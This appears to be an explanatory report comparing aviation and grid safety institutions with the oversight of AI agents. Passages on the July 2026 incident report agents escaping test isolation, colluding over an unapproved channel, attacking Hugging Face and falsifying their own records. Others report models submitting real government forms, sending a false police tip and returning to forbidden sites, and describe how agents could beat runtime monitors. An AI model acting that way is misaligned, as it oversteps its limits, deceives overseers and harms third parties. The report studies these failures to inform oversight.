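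| Distance to boundary | Proposed command | Distance after one second | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | Stay at 20 m/s | 70 m | 60 m | The command goes ahead |
| 90 m | Speed up to 24 m/s | 68 m | 82 m | The drone brakes |
| 70 m | Stay at 20 m/s | 50 m | 60 m | The drone brakes |

In the last case the drone stops 20 metres before the boundary, however badly the learned controller behaves.

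This design can make the required evidence practical to collect. If the learned controller proposes a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses at most one dangerous command in a million, together they would fail at most about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, the first claim needs 3,000 hours without a dangerous command. The second needs three million dangerous commands without a miss, and a simulator can generate those commands. Confidence in the combined claim is slightly lower than in each part, and multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller does.

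The monitor can also break without anybody noticing, as the alarm software in Ohio did. The FAA's rule of thumb for hidden failures in aircraft is that the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks should not exceed one in 1,000. By that rule, a monitor that breaks once in 100,000 hours on average needs a manual or automatic test at least every 100 hours.

Runtime assurance cannot correct a wrong model of the danger. If a strong tailwind reduced the drone's braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the drone would need 80 metres to stop. It would still start braking 70 metres from the boundary and would cross it, even though the monitor had done every calculation correctly.

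A shared sensor causes a similar problem. If the controller and the monitor both use a position reading that is 30 metres out, the monitor can classify the drone as safe when it is not. The original MCAS would have been no safer with a monitor that read the same faulty sensor.

Some tasks have no known safe state. An aircraft can climb away from the ground, but one that has lost both engines has no simple manoeuvre that is always safe. Even load shedding, the grid's usual last resort, would have been the wrong fallback for a monitor to choose during the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

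### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of neural networks directly. Their best-known example is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which issues instructions to turn rather than climb or descend. Its table of values exceeded two gigabytes, and its developers worried that approved aircraft computers would not have enough memory for it. They trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which needed less than three megabytes in total.

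Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible advisories (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks also produce an advisory for every untested combination of inputs, and any of those advisories could be wrong.

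A proof can cover every input in a range at once. For example, a tiny network might subtract 3 from its input, replace a negative result with zero, and double what remains. If the input lies between 0 and 5, the first step gives a number between −3 and 2, the second between 0 and 2, and the third between 0 and 4. The output therefore never exceeds 4 for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

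Checking that a network always has a required property gets harder as the network grows. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit can be "on" or "off", so there are 2^300 combinations, far too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes a faster method, a program that searches for an input that would break the property. The program first lets some units break the rule that negative numbers become zero, then repairs them one at a time. It tries the on and off cases separately for a unit only if repeated repairs fail. Doing this for about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

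The researchers checked three kinds of property: that the networks do not order unnecessary turns, give inconsistent advisories in neighbouring situations, or call for strong turns when there is plenty of time left. They proved most of the properties they tried, found inputs that violated some of the others, and ran out of computing time on a few. The program that produced the proofs used rounded arithmetic for speed and regularly checked that the errors stayed small, but *Reluplex* acknowledges that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

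Even a perfect proof of these properties would not show that ACAS Xu prevents collisions. Each property covers a single decision, while a collision depends on a series of decisions and on what the other aircraft does. The proofs also assume that the five input numbers are correct.

Verification has improved a lot since then, but only for certain questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 competing tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates ranges much as in the small example above, runs quickly on graphics processors, and splits the problem when the ranges are too wide. The test problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, along with far larger image-recognition networks.

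A typical question in the competition is whether any small change to one particular picture can change the network's answer. An engineer who gets a "no" still doesn't know whether the original answer was right, or how the network will handle a different picture. A proof about a series of decisions would need to cover several uses of the same network. The competition's new language for stating problems can at least describe these, which the old one couldn't.

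The tools can also be wrong. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Because of rounding, the judges could in principle have accepted two contradictory answers to the same question under earlier rules. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but some borderline cases still depend on the exact software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

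### Listed faults and silent trials on the grid

Grid planners usually simulate a list of faults rather than calculate a probability for each one. The list covers the single failures in the N-1 rule and the more plausible double failures. According to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), these studies begin up to a year ahead and continue until the day of operation, when American operators must reassess the grid at least every 30 minutes. A company could test a learned controller on the same faults and see whether it keeps the simulated grid within its limits.

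The test results depend on how complete the list of faults is and how accurately the model represents the grid. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European failure in which a switch inside a substation opened and split the substation in two. Power moved to other lines and overloaded them, and within 20 seconds the grid had split into two islands. Engineers knew that this switch could open, but they left it out of their studies because their model did not include the switches inside substations. A learned controller trained on that model would never have encountered the fault, and a test on the same model would not have revealed the gap.

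Real faults are too rare to fill such gaps quickly. Hu and colleagues report around 2,000 faults on 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage line in China, or one a year for every 310 kilometres. At that rate, a 100-kilometre line would have a fault about every three years. Developers can add data from other lines or from simulations, but the patterns may differ from those on the line they want to protect. Conventional relays also fail on unexpected faults, but more predictably.

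A success rate that sounds excellent may still be too low for grid protection. Hu and colleagues estimate that a learned protection scheme with 99.9% success would cause dozens of errors a day if companies used it across a major grid. By comparison, NERC counted 1,085 misoperations across its whole territory in 2024, or about three a day.

In a silent trial, the learned system receives live data and records what it would have done, but its output has no effect. NATS did this at Heathrow before controllers used its runway cameras. Suppose such a system monitored 30,000 arrivals without once reporting a runway clear when it was not. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be one false report in 10,000 arrivals. Heathrow has about 650 landings a day, so this would mean one every 15 days. Most would do no harm, because the next aircraft would be far enough away or the controller would see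 the problem, but the rate would still be far higher than one in a billion.

Silent trials are more informative for a system that observes than for one that acts. If a camera reports that the runway is clear, engineers can check whether it was. But if a grid controller would have opened a line and the operator did something else, engineers have to estimate the effect of opening it with the same kind of simulation they were trying to check. A trial may also be too short to include any faults, and a year of silent running on the 100-kilometre line would probably include none.

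Bringing a new tool into a control room can take many years, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues, and operators may switch it off if it raises false alarms. Hu and colleagues recommend starting where a mistake cannot endanger the grid, regularly comparing the learned system with a conventional method, and keeping a backup. One of the two existing uses they describe is a small neural network that detects whether the electric arc at a fault has gone out, so that a line does not reconnect too early. The network performs this one narrow task within a procedure that engineers fixed in advance.

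### Building the limits into the controller

Dai and his co-authors argue that a controller should be designed so that it cannot break the grid's fixed limits. Telling a language model to respect a limit does not enforce it, and penalising violations during training only makes them rarer. An external check can block bad commands, but then the model only proposes actions and the check determines which are carried out. The check also takes time, which the fastest grid controls may not have.

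Suppose two power stations must together supply exactly 500 MW and neither can produce more than 400 MW. If a learned controller chooses both outputs freely, it may choose 300 MW and 250 MW, which is 50 MW too much. Engineers can instead let it choose only the first station's share of the total, between 20% and 80%, and calculate both outputs from that. The two outputs then always add up to 500 MW and stay within both stations' limits, however badly the controller has learned.

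This is strong evidence about the limits engineers have written down, but no evidence about any others. For example, nobody had written a limit on how many of the Spanish plants could disconnect at once. *Assured Autonomy* is also a conceptual paper and does not test its approach on a real grid.

### When nobody can list the actions

An AI agent with many tools is much harder to test than a controller that sets one number. With 90 tools, about as many as the household agents had, there are more than 10^19 possible sequences of ten steps, not counting each tool's settings. The 3/n rule still works for a fixed set of tasks, but an agent that invents new sequences may soon be doing tasks outside that set. Al-Refai and colleagues add that the agent's errors can build up from step to step and that some of its actions may be irreversible.

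Formal proof is no easier for a language model. The ACAS Xu researchers could state their properties as limits on five numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for every instruction, alarm and document the model might read, or for every harmful action it might take in response.

A power company can list the commands that its equipment accepts. If an agent can affect the grid only by opening a line or changing a power station's output, a monitor can check those commands without understanding the agent's reasoning. The monitor must predict each command's effect on the grid as earlier commands have left it, because opening either of two lines may be safe while opening both causes an overload.

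The monitor also needs measurements that the agent cannot change. Otherwise a false status, like the one a household agent gave to a disconnected plug, would mislead the monitor too.

Dai and colleagues would give an agent more autonomy only when someone can measure whether it is staying within safe limits, the response to a violation is ready in advance, and a named person is responsible for handling it. An agent that can only adjust a battery between fixed limits could meet these conditions, but one that can write and run its own programs on the control-room computers could not, because no monitor can reliably predict what an arbitrary program will do. It would first have to lose that ability or submit each program to a person with the time and skill to check it.

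## Which conditions behind the two industries' safety record are missing for AI agents?

Most AI agents in 2026 lack most of the conditions behind the safety record of aviation and power grids, although engineers and legislators could supply some of them. Engineers in the two industries have for decades trusted machines such as the relay, which can take one action, behaves the same way until someone changes it, and does not look for a way around its settings. An AI agent that can only adjust a battery between fixed limits is much like these machines. The two industries also have institutions that learn from mistakes: pilots report close calls, outsiders investigate accidents, and regulators can punish companies that break safety standards.

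### A short list of permitted actions

TCAS II can affect a flight only by giving one of a few instructions, so its designers could test every kind of instruction before airlines relied on it.

Developers usually give AI agents much more freedom. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the agents people downloaded could work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things like browse the web or control a computer. Download figures show what developers normally build, but not how many people use such agents for urgent or dangerous work.

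Counting an agent's tools can also understate its freedom, because a web browser is a single tool that can submit almost any form on the internet. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

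A company can still write a short list of permitted actions for its own agent. The assistant for the Greek grid had nine tools, none of which could switch equipment. The obstacle is mainly commercial, because people buy general agents to do things that nobody listed in advance. That advantage matters less in an emergency with a short deadline, when nobody has tested an unplanned action. Such an action is sometimes the right one, as the landing on the Hudson River was, but this is a better reason to keep a skilled person available than to give an agent many tools.

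### Behaviour that stays the same between approved changes

An airline cannot rewrite the logic of TCAS II. The manufacturer needs approval for a new version, and every aircraft with that version then follows the same rules, so past experience is good evidence of how the system will behave. This also means that known faults stay in service for a long time. European rules gave airlines until December 2015, more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision, to install the version with better logic for reversing an advisory.

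AI suppliers replace their models far more often, and an agent's behaviour can change even when the model does not, because it also depends on the agent's instructions and what it reads while working. It may also depend on whether the model recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing how a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. A power-grid relay, by contrast, responds to a technician's simulated fault exactly as it does to a real one.

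Outside testers often see only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, when the company uses an unreleased model internally. Apollo sells safety services and wants access to such models, but the July 2026 incident supports its argument, because an unreleased model caused most of the damage.

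A power company doesn't have to accept model updates. It can buy one version, keep the same instructions, and repeat all its tests before changing either. This would restore much of the stability that engineers are used to. It works best for networks like those in ACAS Xu, which read five numbers. A language model that reads alarms, emails and engineers' notes will keep receiving text that nobody has tested it on, even if the model and its instructions stay the same. The company could limit the agent's input to a few measurements, but then it might not need a language model.

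### A machine that does not work around its limits

A machine like a relay can fail, but it doesn't search for ways around the limits engineers put on it. They can therefore test a limit once and expect it to work equally well next month, provided that nothing breaks.

AI agents violated this assumption in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, went beyond their assigned tasks, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main intrusion happened between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

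Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how an automatic scorer would mark their work. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as out of scope, but they took part anyway.

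The case for runtime assurance is weaker when agents search for dangerous commands that the monitor misses. A monitor that misses one such command in a million is excellent protection against occasional accidents. But suppose 700 agents each try 1,000 different commands. If every attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting through, there is about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds, and the agent that finds it can tell the others.

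The test was unusual because OpenAI had asked the models to break into software and had switched off safeguards that it uses in public products. An agent that balances a battery has no such task, so a repeat in a control room is less likely. But agents have also gone beyond their limits in more ordinary work. The Anthropic model with the visa forms was only supposed to fill in a practice form. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes agents that a testing firm told never to give up on an impossible task. They looked for answers on another organisation's live website. When the firm redirected them to a local copy, they recognised the copy and twice returned to the real site.

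Computer security offers a stronger answer. Grid companies already design their networks assuming that an intruder will look for gaps, and they can treat an agent as a possible intruder. They would give it only the passwords it needs, keep its limits in equipment it cannot reprogram, and pay people to try to defeat those limits. As with relays and Auto-GCAS, a simple device would still have final control, but the testing would have to be much more hostile than it is for a relay.

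### Failures that do not strike every unit at once

The spare capacity that grid operators keep under the N-1 rule protects customers only if failures mostly happen one at a time. Relays usually fail separately because companies buy them from different manufacturers over decades and set each one for its own line. The results were severe when equipment shared a weakness. Relays at many Spanish power plants responded to high voltage within seconds of each other, and every 737 MAX had the same flaw in MCAS, so regulators had to ground the whole fleet.

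Copies of one AI model are nearly identical. Suppose 100 substations each use a copy of the same agent, and each copy mishandles 1% of situations. If their errors are independent, an average of one substation fails at a time, and five or more fail together only about 0.3% of the time. If the copies all make the same mistake in the same situation, none fail 99% of the time, and all 100 fail together the other 1%. The average number of errors is the same, but the grid's spare capacity could cover only the independent failures.

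The July incident shows how quickly many agents can go wrong together. About 1,200 agents found the unapproved channel they used to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the channel as the attack grew quickly joined in. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the unreleased model, so the agents were not all copies of one model. They also influenced each other, which is another way independent units can fail together.

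The 90% figure does not apply to every copy, because most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the channel. Those that did were often stuck on impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Nobody knows how many more would have joined if they had found the channel.

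Dietterich recommends building AI systems from several diverse models, so that a critical error in one is less likely to affect the whole system. A grid company could also install an update at a few substations first and wait before installing it elsewhere. Both measures help, though models from different suppliers may have learned from much of the same text, and a trial of a few weeks will not reveal a fault that appears once in ten years. Identical copies also have an advantage, because engineers can correct an error in all of them at once, but a mistake in the correction would affect every copy too.

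### Confidential reporting of near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

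The Aviation Safety Reporting System came out of this accident. NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, has run it since 1976. The FAA does not run it because pilots did not want to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of what went wrong, NASA removes the names, and its analysts alert others to the danger. In return, the FAA generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

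A good reporting system doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in a review that the FAA and the Army had not sufficiently identified and addressed these recurring risks, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

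OpenAI also had warnings before July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw agents using an unapproved channel and reaching the internet in late May. The people who led the response to a related fault on 5 July did not know how significant the May discovery was. As at United, a few people knew of the warning but had no reliable way to pass it on.

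The US government took a first step towards a reporting system in October 2026, when three agencies published voluntary practices for AI developers. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. Companies can report either kind to the agencies. A White House task force had also told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and a few days later it assigned an official to design a process for this.

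None of this protects the company or employee who reports. As Hoefer points out, a candid report about what failed and what engineers knew helps prevent the next incident, but it also helps anyone suing the company. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends requiring reports of near misses and trying out legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. The FAA's leniency is a useful precedent, but it protects individuals from a regulator and would not stop a lawsuit by an injured passenger.

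AI companies also have to notice near misses, which is harder for them than for pilots, who usually know when they have narrowly missed a mountain. When a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, the company didn't detect it until late September and notified the police in early October.

However, an agent can leave a far more complete record than a pilot can give from memory. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, compares such records with aircraft flight recorders and wants companies to use them to review failures and near misses. Automatic searches could find close calls that nobody noticed at the time. But unlike an autopilot, which cannot edit the flight recorder, some agents in July tried to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7% of the records they assessed.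 A reliable log therefore has to come from a system that the agent cannot access.

### Independent investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board has been separate from the FAA since 1975, so it can criticise the agency that approved an aircraft. It has the legal power to demand documents and testimony. Its conclusions about an accident's cause are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. It cannot order anyone to change an aircraft, but it publishes its recommendations, and the FAA has to reply to them.

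International rules require similar investigations elsewhere, to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, but countries follow these rules unevenly. The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* quotes an IATA executive who said in November 2026 that investigators publish a final report for only about half of the accidents they examine.

The inquiry into OpenAI's agents had much weaker powers. The three investigators spent a total of six days on the company's premises and concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose this period. The inquiry's scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public.

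The inquiry also had strengths. The investigators took no payment, received more than a thousand complete records of agents' work, and could tell readers if they disagreed with an important omission. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they depended on an invitation and could not examine whether the company's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address that cause. Such investigations could take weeks or months.

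Several AI companies now also let outsiders study their systems without waiting for an accident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require the team to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. The team may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

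OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on matters such as publication, conflicts of interest and discussions with employees. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and may publicly describe the limits of its own access.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.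 Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of organisations but also concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators could see problems that an investigator would find only after an accident, which is the best argument for the voluntary approach. But because the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic could ask its evaluators to leave, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

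### Binding standards

Reliability standards for the North American grid were voluntary for decades. The industry founded NERC in 1968, after a large blackout in the northeast, but NERC could not fine a company that ignored its rules. Investigators of the 2003 blackout found that companies had violated several of the standards, and their first recommendation was to make them compulsory. The US Congress passed a law to do this in 2005, and the first enforceable standards took effect in 2007, with fines of up to a million dollars a day for each violation.

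For AI agents, the comparable arrangements of 2025 and 2026 are mostly voluntary.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on advanced AI, SB 53 | Published safety plans and reports of the most serious incidents | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Yes, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models | Yes, but it requires no independent investigation |
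| US federal practices of October 2026 | Definitions, advice on keeping evidence, and channels for reports | No |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | A pledge by six companies to accept outside auditors or evaluators | No |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuing access to models and staff | No law requires it; each company agrees the terms |
| METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI | Investigation of one incident | No |

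The binding laws are narrower than their names might suggest. California's legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits before it passed SB 53 in 2025. Under that law, a loss of control over a model is reportable if it kills or injures someone. GovAI notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the authorities do not have to share the lessons with other developers.

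None of these arrangements specifies which urgent actions an AI agent may take alone, the way grid standards fix the frequencies at which relays disconnect customers. Aviation is closer to having such rules. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA extended its guidance in June 2026 to advanced automation, including systems where the human user may not be present. But EASA had not yet replied to public comments on its proposed regulations.

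Neely argues that voluntary records usually come before effective laws. Insurers paid Lloyd's Register to inspect ships long before governments regulated them, and American fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices from 1894. NERC's history partly supports him, because its compulsory standards built on almost 40 years of voluntary ones. It also shows the danger of waiting, because Congress acted only after the 2003 blackout. Neely's other example is a pair of frank reports about the agents that returned to the live website. He thinks both organisations published because each knew the other would. That pressure is missing when the victim doesn't know anything happened.

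### Can good organisations prevent every catastrophe?

Better institutions would help less if some fast, complex technologies caused disasters regardless of who ran them, as Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought this happens in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions mean that parts affect each other in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that there is no time or slack to interrupt them. In such systems, he thought, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen or stopped. Extra safety devices do not solve the problem, because they add more parts that can interact.

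Perrow added that no organisation can manage such a system well. Tight coupling requires strict central control, so that everyone responds quickly and in the same way, but complex interactions require people on the spot to investigate and improvise. He did not believe that one organisation could do both.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do that. On an aircraft carrier, officers give orders through a strict hierarchy in routine conditions. When operations speed up, authority passes to whoever has the relevant experience, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later attributed such safety records to the organisations' habits of attention, including a constant search for small signs of failure.

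The two theories are hard to test against each other. Believers in normal accidents can say that a safe organisation just hasn't had its accident yet, while believers in high reliability can blame any accident on slipping standards. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to compare the theories more fairly in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining close calls with American nuclear weapons. He found many more than the good safety record suggested, and concluded that Perrow's theory of normal accidents explained them better. The high-reliability researchers never claimed that every organisation could match the ones they studied.

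The July incident also fits both explanations. A follower of Perrow would point out that the agents combined weaknesses in several systems in ways that OpenAI had not foreseen, and that repairing the affected service did not stop them. A follower of La Porte would point to the warning in late May that did not reach the right people. The second explanation gives OpenAI something to improve, but it does not show that the improvement would have prevented the incident.

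For AI agents that act in seconds or less, the theories lead to different advice. Under high-reliability theory, organisations should train their staff, encourage open reporting, and give anyone the authority to call a halt. These measures can help an organisation prepare for failures and learn from them, but nobody can improvise or call a halt during an action that takes milliseconds. Perrow's theory predicts that networks of fast agents will have accidents however good their owners are. Under his theory, owners should simplify the system, slow it down, or do without it where an accident would be intolerable.

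Shneiderman mentions flash crashes in stock markets, in which automatic trading caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. After the crash of May 2010, American exchanges introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, which gave people time to find out what was happening. Market managers can also use trading records to repair much of the damage. A grid cannot pause, but its operators can limit how many devices an agent may switch in one minute, or divide control among agents that do not communicate.

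Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply Perrow's idea to AI in infrastructure. They warn that a small fault in closely connected systems can spread far beyond its starting point, particularly through electricity and communications. They still accept full automation for balancing loads within milliseconds if the system has preset limits and a fallback. They would require human approval for restoring supply and leave crises to people. They argue for these categories without testing them, and the categories overlap in practice, since a grid crisis may also require a response within milliseconds.

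### Dietterich's combined organisation

Dietterich sides with the high-reliability researchers, but he thinks nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting unless the system and the people around it together form a high-reliability organisation. He mentions that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on ships with the Aegis automatic defence system after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

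Dietterich's main example is face recognition. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used it to find 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91% of the total. A police force could cope with this if officers checked every alarm carefully. But an officer who gets the same false alarm from a body camera while facing someone who may be armed has no time to check it. Only this second use fails Dietterich's condition, although the software is equally accurate in both.

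The condition is useful for AI agents because it applies to a particular use of a model rather than to the model itself. A grid company with trained operators, tested limits and a habit of investigating small errors might safely use an agent that would be dangerous at a company without them. But Perrow's argument still partly holds. If an agent can cause a disaster faster than anyone can respond, the company's good habits can help only before the agent starts work, mainly through the limits its engineers set.

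Dietterich also wants AI systems to watch for unusual behaviour in themselves and their human colleagues, and to have the authority to halt operations if a team becomes overconfident or inattentive. Such a system might have noticed that the Ohio operators were relying on alarms that had gone silent. It would also need careful limits, because a false alarm that stopped a grid controller during a storm could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent, while one that stopped a laboratory test would waste only an afternoon. The July agents' attempts to falsify their records are another reason to have separate equipment monitor an agent, and to let that equipment call a person or switch to a tested fallback rather than just halt operations.

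## How can one decide which actions AI may take without asking?

Equipment that can act, call a person or switch to a fallback needs a rule for choosing among the three. The rule has to account for how likely the emergency is to be real, how much harm a needless action would do, and whether a person can answer in time. The formula below shows one way to combine these factors. The formula and its numbers are invented for this report, and no grid company or aviation authority uses them.

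### Acting at once or asking first

Suppose an AI system detects a possible emergency and has one remedy, which it can apply immediately or propose to a person. Six quantities matter:

- *q* is the chance that the emergency is real.
- *M* is the loss if it is real and nobody does anything.
- *a* is the share of *M* that the action averts. It is negative if the action makes things worse.
- *F* is the cost of the action if there is no emergency.
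- *r* is the chance that a person approves in time in a real emergency.
- *e* is the chance that a person approves a false alarm.

| | Loss in a real emergency | Loss in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | (1 − a)M | F |
| Ask first | (1 − ra)M | eF |

Multiplying each loss by its probability and comparing the two rows shows that acting at once is better when:

**q · a · (1 − r) · M > (1 − q) · (1 − e) · F**

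The left side is the harm from waiting for a person who doesn't approve in time, and the right side is the harm from needless actions that a person would have stopped.

In two example cases, *a* = 0.9, *e* = 0.2 and *M* = 100. In the first, *F* is 5 and *r* is 0.38, which is the share of collision-avoidance advisories that pilots had followed after eight seconds, as measured by EUROCONTROL's original method. The left side is then 55.8*q* and the right side is 4(1 − *q*), so the system should act at once if *q* exceeds about 7%. In the second, the person has plenty of time, so *r* is 0.95, and *F* is 50. The system should then act at once only if *q* exceeds about 90%.

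The system can also ignore the alarm. By the same arithmetic, asking beats doing nothing above about 3% in the first case and 10% in the second. Asking is best only between 3% and 7% when the person is slow and the action has little downside, but between 10% and 90% when the person is quick and the action has a large downside.

### When the remedy might do harm

If *a* is negative, the left side of the formula is at most zero and the right side is at least zero, so no value of *q* justifies acting at once, even if the emergency is certain. The Spanish load-shedding relays correctly detected that the frequency was falling, but this did not make disconnecting customers a good remedy, since it raised the voltage further.

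Engineers can estimate *a* for a familiar fault by simulating it, but *a* is uncertain for an unfamiliar one, and a more accurate alarm does not reduce that uncertainty. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in new conditions an automatic system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

Suppose a remedy has an 80% chance of averting 90% of the loss and a 20% chance of making it 50% worse, so that on average it averts 62%. Suppose also that an operator with enough time would approve 95% of the helpful actions and only 30% of the harmful ones. In a real emergency, acting without asking gains 3.6% of *M* from helpful actions the operator would have missed, and loses 7% from harmful ones the operator would have refused. Asking is therefore better whatever the value of *q*, even though the remedy helps on average.

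Human judgment protects well against an unsuitable remedy only when the operator has time to use it. If the operator has only seconds and approves 38% of the helpful actions and 10% of the harmful ones, acting gains about 45% of *M* and loses 9%. With *F* = 5, the system should act if *q* exceeds about 10%.

### Who should abort a take-off?

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, analysed a similar choice for an aircraft whose engine may have failed during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and otherwise continue, because braking at V1 or faster might not stop the aircraft before the end of the runway. According to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and start slowing down.

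In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) analyzes how a pilot responds to an engine alert and compares the expected losses at four points. He assumes that the alert may be false and that the pilot may misjudge it or hesitate. A pilot who hesitates follows one of two policies, trusting the alert or distrusting it. Wrong and late decisions lead to different losses, such as those from an unnecessary stop, an emergency landing after dumping fuel, or an overrun.

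| When the alert comes | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot, even allowing for delay or error |
| Near V1, when a pilot who doesn't hesitate can still begin to stop in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| Closer to V1, when only the automatic system can begin to stop in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| Too close to V1 for either to begin in time | The automatic system |

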